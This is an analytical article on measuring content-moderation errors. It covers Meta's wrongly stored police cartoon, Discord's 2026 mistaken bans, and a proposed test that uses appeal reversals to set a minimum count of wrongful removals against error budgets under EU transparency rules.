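This method has two weaknesses. If only one user in 200 appeals, the software has to remove 2,000 copies before the platform has ten appeals to look at. And if the second reviewers misread a rule the same way the first reviewers did, they will reject the appeals and the alarm will not go off.

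Meta described part of such a process in its 2025 DSA report on Facebook. Once a tool is running, Meta monitors how many actions it takes, how many users appeal and how many of them win. If the numbers look abnormal, its engineers "may investigate". For a stored image, Meta reviews the entry again. For a classifier, it has people label a sample of recent decisions, or retires the classifier if it is clearly broken. If the tool limits how fast accounts can act, engineers check whether the limit is still stopping bots.

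These steps are sensible, but Meta set no deadline for investigations in that description and didn't commit to correcting removals that nobody had appealed. It also didn't publish how many investigations it had carried out or how many faults it had found.

### The cartoon that stayed in the store

A case from Colombia shows how such a process can fail. In September 2020, during protests after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it sixteen months later, although it had been viewed only three times and nobody had reported it.

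According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer mistakenly put the image in a store meant for material from criminal organisations. Meta normally requires two reviewers to agree before an image goes into such a store. Meta can also set a store to search posts that are already on the platform, which would explain how software found a comment from 2020.

The software removed the cartoon wherever it found a copy. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times, or 98%. But the image stayed in the store, so the software could go on removing it.

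The removals and successful appeals did trigger an alert to Meta's engineers at about the time Meta removed this user's comment. But when the Oversight Board asked about the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the image again. The Board couldn't determine whether the engineers had told the staff who could have judged the image, and Meta couldn't say when it would have dealt with the alert.

The user in this case also appealed and lost. The second reviewer kept the comment down for a different reason, that it broke the rule on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong. The user was therefore presumably one of the five whose appeals failed. The failed appeal made the case eligible for the Board. If all 215 appeals had succeeded, none of these users would have had a reason to go to the Board, and the image might have stayed in the store for longer.

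After the Oversight Board took the case, Meta restored the comment, reversed all the remaining removals of the cartoon and cancelled the resulting strikes and other penalties. The 210 successful appeals had not been enough to bring back every copy, although Meta's help page says that one successful appeal can be enough.

Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed but barred it from publishing the number, arguing that the number would not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. If 5% of the affected users appealed, Meta removed 4,300 copies, and if 1% did, it removed 21,500. The Board called the result "extremely disproportionate".

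The Board recommended that Meta reassess stored images when many users appeal and win, limit the time between flagging such an image and removing it, and publish the error rates of its stores for each rule. Meta could not have published those rates in 2022, because it audited stores one by one and had no overall measure of their accuracy. It told the Board that it was working on one.

Meta's 2025 report on Facebook in the EU partly meets the first recommendation, since it describes re-reviewing entries with abnormal figures, but it gives no time limit. Its accuracy figures don't show how often the stores are wrong or which rules the errors fall under.

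One case can't show how often Meta fails to act on such alerts. When the company corrects an error promptly, the Board has little reason to hear of it, so the cases that become public are mostly failures. But the cartoon case shows that 98% of appeals can succeed without the company fixing the cause. That rate should have been a warning, because reviewers almost never agree so strongly unless the first decisions share a fault.

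### Discord's 8,000 mistaken bans

The chat service Discord has software that flags uploads resembling known harmful material. It is supposed to pause a user's uploads while a member of staff checks the image. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a bug banned the accounts instead. The bug kept them banned even after staff had judged the images correctly and "reviewed and cleared" the accounts.

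LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026) reports that the bug skipped the human check. Discord instead says that its staff decided correctly but the decision had no effect, which is more troubling.

The bans began in May 2026 and continued until early July. Discord's support team counted about 8,200 banned accounts up to the last week and another 200 over the final weekend. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, put the first figure at about 8,000, so the total is between about 8,200 and 8,400.

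Discord's users brought the problem to light. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) traces the controversy to one person's post on X, which warned that any image of a square grid could lead to a permanent ban. Others reported losing accounts over images of chessboards and Minecraft inventory screens. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, describes a user who said Discord had accused them of posting child sexual abuse material because of a Minecraft screenshot. Discord publicly acknowledged the bug on 7 July, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026).

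The daily number of bans had probably not risen. Even if the bug started on 1 May, the 8,200 bans by early July average almost 130 a day, compared with about 100 a day for the 200 over the final weekend. But the latest mistakes were easy to describe and absurd enough to spread. According to Vishnevskiy, the earlier bans had involved other harmless images, and users may have found those bans harder to connect.

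Discord gave no figure for appeals in its public explanation, so it isn't clear whether the banned users didn't appeal, appealed and lost, or won without anyone looking into the cause. Sorting appeals by stored image might not have helped, because the fault was in what the system did after a match. Sorting by penalty and the outcome of the staff review would have been more useful.

Discord could have found the bug without any appeals. Its staff had already cleared the accounts, so the company only needed to list every account that the system had banned even though a reviewer had cleared it. That list should have been empty, but by the end of May it could have held thousands of accounts. The company admitted that it "should have caught this sooner" and promised better safeguards, but did not say what they would be.

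Discord also said it had unbanned everyone affected by the bug, which would include people who had never complained. Meta also corrected the cases of people who hadn't complained after the Board stepped in over the cartoon. Windows Central reports that X users attached a note disputing Discord's announcement, and LevelUp found commenters who still couldn't get into their accounts. Some of them may have lost their accounts for other reasons, and only Discord has the records to check.

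## What can reversal figures prove, and what else must be published?

A reversal rate can't show how often a platform is wrong, but a count of reversals can give a minimum number of mistakes. If Platform A restores 12,000 posts because it misjudged them, it made at least 12,000 mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three people at Meta, turns this into a test that a platform could run on its own records.

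### A minimum that holds whoever appeals

There were at least as many wrongful removals as posts restored on appeal, even if the people who appealed weren't typical users. If only professional photographers appealed, each post they won back would still have been wrongly removed, and any mistakes affecting other users would add to the total. But the reversal rate would then be an unreliable estimate of the error rate across all removals.

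The minimum can show that a platform exceeded its error budget, the share of wrong removals it declares in advance that it will tolerate. In the paper's example, a platform with a 3% budget makes 1,000,000 removals, so it tolerates up to 30,000 mistakes. After appeals, it reverses 47,000 removals, or 4.7%, so it has missed its target. Establishing this doesn't require drawing a sample or guessing what users who did not appeal thought.

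Some of the 47,000 reversals may not be real admissions of error, for instance because a reviewer restored a post that did break the rules. If D is the number of removals, R the number of reversals, b the budget and ε the share of reversals that were not real errors, the platform has missed its target when

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

The two sides are equal when ε is 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%. The platform could therefore avoid the conclusion only if at least 36.2% of its successful appeals should not have counted. The paper recommends publishing this break-even figure so readers can judge whether it is plausible. To measure ε, a platform can have reviewers judge a sample of successful appeals again without telling them the outcome.

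The test can be applied before the time for appeals runs out, because later appeals can only add to the count. The platform with 47,000 reversals would pass 30,000 once about 64% of them had come in. If it were heading for 150,000, it would pass 30,000 after 20%.

### The conditions

A platform must divide reversals by the group of removals they came from. Suppose it makes 2,000,000 removals in spring and 500,000 in summer, and eventually reverses 2% of each, half in the same season and half in the next. In summer it would record 20,000 reversals of spring removals and 5,000 of summer removals. Dividing these 25,000 by the summer's 500,000 removals gives 5%, so the platform would appear to exceed a 3% budget even though it reversed only 2% of each season's removals.

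In the first half of 2025, the posts Facebook restored in the EU under its fraud rule amounted to 12.8% of those it removed. If the limit for wrongful removals under that rule were 10%, Facebook would seem to have exceeded it unless about 22% of the restorations didn't correct real errors. But Meta notes that some restorations follow complaints from earlier periods, so outsiders can't use these figures to test whether Facebook stayed within the limit.

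The second review must also have used the same evidence and standard as the first, which the paper requires for any reversal to count as an error. The platform must count each reversed decision once, even if its records list the same case twice. It must also leave out restorations that did not come from an appeal, such as those made when engineers reverse all of a faulty classifier's decisions. Many of those posts may also have been wrongly removed, but the platform would have to establish that separately.

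*Accounting for Trust and Safety* treats mismatched records as the most likely reason for an apparent breach and advises platforms to rule them out first. Even if there is no breach, a platform that can't match its reversals to its removals doesn't know which decisions its published accuracy figure covers.

Finally, the platform has to set its error budget for that particular group of removals before it sees the results. If 3% is only a long-term average or an aspiration, 4.7% in one quarter means the quarter was bad, not that the platform broke a commitment. The budget also has to be independent of the appeals. If a platform calculates its accuracy as the share of removals it did not reverse, reversals can never show that this figure is wrong.

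### What the minimum shows for Italian posts

Meta restored 23.1% of the ordinary Italian posts that its software removed from Facebook in the first half of 2025. If every restoration corrected a real error, at least 23.1% of those removals were wrongful, so the software's precision for Italian was at most 76.9%.

This figure suits the test better than the one for fraud. Meta counted only restorations of posts that it had removed during those six months, and it stopped counting a month after they ended, so including any restorations it missed would raise the minimum. But some of Meta's restorations don't correct a mistake, such as those of links that are no longer malicious, and Meta doesn't say how many of the Italian restorations were like this.

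Meta declared no error budget for Italian, so it can't be said to have exceeded one. If it had declared 10%, roughly the share of removals it later found to be wrongful in its worldwide samples, it would have to show that about 57% of the Italian restorations were not real errors to claim it had stayed within budget. That would be strange for a system meant to correct errors, but only Meta has the records to rule it out.

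Slovenian has a minimum of 5.9%, but its true error rate could be higher than the Italian one if Slovenian speakers rarely appeal.

Successful complaints about posts left up give a similar minimum for what a platform misses. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* describes a hypothetical platform that makes 1,000,000 removals, then takes down another 140,000 posts that it had left up when users first reported them. Even if all the original removals were right, the platform's recall, the share of rule-breaking posts it caught, was at most 87.7% (1,000,000 of 1,140,000). This limit holds only if the million includes every correct removal, whichever team or program made it.

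In the first half of 2025, Facebook took down 190,252 ordinary posts in the EU after users objected to its rejection of their reports. Compared with 23.8 million removals, these missed posts mean that recall, the share of violating posts removed, was at most 99.2%. For the following half-year, Facebook reported a recall of 52% for its software. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they show how far a minimum count of missed posts based on complaints can fall below the true number.

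### Why passing the test proves nothing

Platforms A and B each reversed 12,000 of 1,000,000 removals, or 1.2%. Both would pass a test that compares this rate with a 3% error limit, although 20% of B's removals were wrong. The test can show that a platform exceeded the limit, but not that it stayed within it.

If a platform allows appeals against only 25,000 of its 1,000,000 removals, it can reverse at most 2.5% of them, so it would stay within a 3% budget even if every removal was wrongful. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* recommends that platforms label such results "uninformative" and decide beforehand when the label applies. Otherwise, the categories with no right of appeal would appear to have the fewest errors.

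A platform can also pass the test by granting fewer appeals. If the platform with 47,000 reversals told its reviewers to reject appeals in doubtful cases and reversals fell to 29,000, it would be back within its 3% budget. But it would have made just as many wrongful removals and left 18,000 more users without a remedy. Reviewers who misread a rule the same way the software does have the same effect, though unintentionally. The test gives less protection to groups that rarely appeal, since they add few reversals to the count.

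The paper reports that its first attempt to strengthen the test with an audit didn't work. In that version, a platform uses the audit to work out the highest plausible number of wrongful removals, including those nobody appealed, and raises an alarm if reversals exceed it.

Suppose 10% of a platform's 1,000,000 removals are wrongful, and an audit of 1,000 removals finds 100 mistakes. Allowing for chance, the upper limit is about 119,000 wrongful removals. The software then gets worse, and 20% of the next 1,000,000 removals are wrongful. A second audit of the same size finds about 200 mistakes, and the upper limit rises to about 225,000. Even if every wronged user appealed and won, the 200,000 reversals would be below the new limit and raise no alarm, although the share of wrongful removals had doubled.

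Reversals can't exceed the true number of mistakes, and the upper limit of an audit's 95% interval falls below that number only about 2.5% of the time. The chance of an alarm, meaning more reversals than the upper limit, is therefore at most about 2.5%, however bad the platform is. An alarm would suggest a problem with the measurement, perhaps because the auditors were more lenient than the appeal reviewers or the sample left out some kinds of removal. The comparison can reveal such problems, but a platform that wants to know whether it kept to its error budget should compare the budget with the audit directly.

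### Reversals as an alarm

Reversal figures have a second legitimate use, which needs no budget. A platform or an outsider can track them over time and investigate sudden changes.

For example, Davy examined Meta's actions against nudity in late 2024, which roughly doubled to 66.6 million within a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) says that people saw less nudity on Facebook and Instagram because the company had adjusted its detection software. The report doesn't mention the restored posts, but more aggressive detection would explain why Meta removed more posts, users saw less nudity and more posts were restored.

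Suppose there were 4 million appeals in each quarter and restorations rose from 1 million to 2.2 million.

| Invented figures, except for the 66.6 million | Quarter before | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures against nudity | 33.3 million | 66.6 million |
| Appeals | 4 million | 4 million |
| Posts restored | 1 million | 2.2 million |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 55% |
| Reversal share | 3.0% | 3.3% |

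The reversal rate more than doubles, while the reversal share hardly changes. Meta may have removed twice as many posts with about the same accuracy, and so made about twice as many mistakes. Its accuracy may instead have fallen sharply, with most of the additional mistakes going unappealed. Or it may have made no more mistakes than before, while the second review became better at recognising them. The minimum number of mistakes rises from 1 million to 2.2 million, but this doesn't prove that the total rose.

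The number of users who won their appeals is also uncertain, because Meta's restorations under the nudity rule include posts that nobody appealed. A single wrongly stored image could account for much of the rise.

A sharp change in reversals shows a platform where to investigate. Meta could have drawn 1,000 removals at random from each of the two quarters and compared the share that were correct, or checked whether the restored posts came mainly from the adjusted software. It may have done so, but it has published no such results.

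A fall in reversals needs the same scrutiny. In January 2025 Meta began to rely less on automation to enforce some rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a drop in removals across a range of rules, followed by fewer appeals and fewer restorations. Meta attributes part of this to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, which is plausible, but a platform that removes half as many posts will restore about half as many even if its error rate stays the same.

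### What outsiders would need

Neither use works well with what platforms publish now. The following would let outsiders check a platform's claims.

| What a platform would publish | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Precision and recall from random samples, for each rule and language, with sample sizes, margins of error and labelling instructions | Estimate how often the platform is wrong, including where nobody appeals |
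| Removals, removals open to appeal, and appeals | See where a low number of reversals means nothing |
| Reversals, matched to the removals they undo | Calculate a valid minimum |
| Time from removal to reversal | Estimate how much of their audience users lost |
| Causes of the mistakes, such as a stored image or a misread rule | Check whether the platform repairs faults |
| An error budget, fixed in advance | Tell whether the platform missed its own target |

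The EU's reporting template already covers some of this for automated removals. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, the main thing missing is a budget, meaning targets that platforms commit to in advance. The DSA requires platforms to disclose what happened but not to set such targets, so a published error rate can't show that a platform missed one.

Platforms should publish the budget with the date they set it and a definition of the removals it covers. The paper also recommends that they state whether each accuracy figure comes from a sample, from appeals or from neither. Readers would then not have to guess what a percentage means, as they do with TikTok's 97.6%.

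### What Facebook's experts asked for in 2019

Such demands are older than the DSA. In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group to assess its published figures on enforcing its rules. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) lists seven members, mostly academics in law, criminology and the social sciences, with Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale as chairs. Facebook paid them a fixed fee before they wrote their report, so the payment did not depend on their conclusions.

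The group saw confidential descriptions of how Facebook sampled and labelled posts and could question its engineers, but it did not see user data or audit the figures. Radha Iyengar Plumb, then Facebook's head of product policy research, wrote in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the group considered Facebook's way of checking its own accuracy well designed, provided the company did what it described.

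The group first recommended publishing accuracy rates, and second, publishing appeal and reversal rates separately. Davy quotes its warning that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". The group also wanted Facebook to show how many decisions software made, and to compare reviewers' judgments with how users understood the rules.

Plumb (2019), in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts*, answered all 15 recommendations. Facebook would carry out five, was exploring six and was looking for alternatives to the other four. It agreed to release counts of appealed and restored posts, and did so at once. It declined to measure itself against users' understanding of the rules, because its research suggested that users often didn't know them. Plumb wrote that it can be hard to say whether a decision was accurate, because reasonable people disagree about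 some posts, and that Facebook was looking for a measure that would account for such cases.

The public therefore got the reversal counts without the accuracy figure that was supposed to accompany them. Facebook later admitted to the Oversight Board that it calculated separate error rates for moderators and software, but it refused to share them, saying the Board did not reasonably need them for its decision. Meta published its first sampled precision figures in December 2025, six and a half years after the group's report. A month later, Davy wrote that the company still hadn't released such figures. It had in fact published worldwide averages, but not precision for nudity, the rule he was examining.

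### Ambiguous cases, cost and gaming

Ambiguous posts make precision harder to measure, but a platform can report them without waiting for a better measure. Suppose three reviewers each judge the same 1,000 removals. They agree that 860 were right and 60 were wrong, and disagree about the other 80. Precision is 86% if all the disputed removals count as wrong and 94% if they all count as right. Publishing both figures would show how much of the uncertainty comes from the rule itself. If reviewers disputed 5% of spam removals and 40% of hate speech removals, the platform would also learn which rule to rewrite.

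The work required is a better objection to detailed figures than to a single average. Facebook's EU report names 14 rules for ordinary posts, and the EU has 24 official languages, which makes 336 combinations. A margin of error of one percentage point would take 3,458 judgments per combination, or about 1.16 million in total. At two minutes each, that is roughly 39,000 hours, or 23 people working for a year. A margin of three points would take 385 judgments per combination, or about 4,300 hours in total.

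These sums assume one reviewer per post, and using three would cost up to three times as much. Some combinations would have too few removals to fill a sample, so the platform could check all of them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* would require budgets only where there are enough removals for a useful test, and would make platforms publish the share of their categories covered. Small languages might then have no budget, though their users already know least about how well moderation works.

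More detail can also help people evade the rules. A spammer would like to know which stored images a platform has deleted or where its classifier is weakest. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, proposed a reporting framework for platforms and suggested giving different audiences different levels of detail for this reason. It also suggested setting priorities so that companies could expand their reports step by step. A platform could publish the number of mistakes that stored images caused and give the list of images only to auditors.

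The most serious objection to error budgets is that companies can game them. A company that risks embarrassment for missing a target will set one that is easy to meet. Successful appeals, for example, would almost never push a company over a 30% budget. The paper proposes requiring companies to publish the figure they use for their internal goals and to explain any change to it, but that would help only if somebody could inspect those goals. A company could also keep its budget and redefine which removals count toward it, for instance by moving those made by its least accurate software into another category.

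A regulator could prevent some of this by prescribing the method, but according to the paper, a mandatory method might be wrong and hard to change. The paper's preferred alternative is to let platforms choose a method and require them to explain it. That approach has been weak under the EU template, where eight networks filled in the same three fields with figures that hardly anyone can compare. A regulator could at least require a random sample of a minimum size without dictating every labelling instruction.

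The test may also rarely find anything. The paper reports no results and concedes that the method would be of little use if reversals were far below the budget everywhere. Facebook's reversal share for ordinary posts in the EU was 3.3%, so a single 10% budget for all of them would have raised no alarm. Separate budgets for each rule would probably reveal more, since the share for fraud was 12.8%.

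### Routes through EU law

Davy sees little chance of better figures from the ordinary transparency reports. The DSA itself lists what the reports must contain, and the Commission's later regulation could set their format but not add new duties. He traces the list to a 2020 consultation in which the Commission asked companies what they already published. The final requirements look very similar, so the law mostly made compulsory what Facebook, Google and others were already doing voluntarily.

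The largest platforms must also assess each year the risks their services pose, including to freedom of expression, and explain how they reduce them. Davy argues that a platform claiming its moderation is effective should have to support the claim with measures such as precision and recall, as several civil society groups have demanded. The yearly assessments could include these measures, along with an error budget stating how many wrongful removals the platform considers acceptable and why.

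So far the risk reports don't offer much of this. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, by the digital rights network EDRi, describes reports that often exceed 100 pages but lack the detail needed to understand platforms' decisions. Some of their metrics are irrelevant to the risk in question.

The law also requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits every year. An auditor with inside access could make checks that outsiders can't, such as tracing a few hundred reversals back to the original removals or finding out whether the auditors' sample includes account closures. KPMG (2026) compared the audit reports and found that results were improving but that moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult.

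Researchers can apply for data under Article 40. To study wrongful removals, they would need the removed posts, with captions, in a random sample that the platform did not choose. The public database can't replace such a sample. As AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out, it doesn't even record the language of the content, so nobody can use it to pick out Italian posts. Studies cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* found that the data tools platforms already offer researchers also omitted about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed.

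If researchers did get a proper random sample, it could be small. With a precision of about 77%, 385 Italian removals would be enough to estimate the true precision to within roughly four points, without relying on Meta's reviewers or on users' decisions to appeal. Only specialists who may lawfully view suspected images of child abuse could check those removals, so independent checks would be hardest to arrange for the accusation that does users the most damage.
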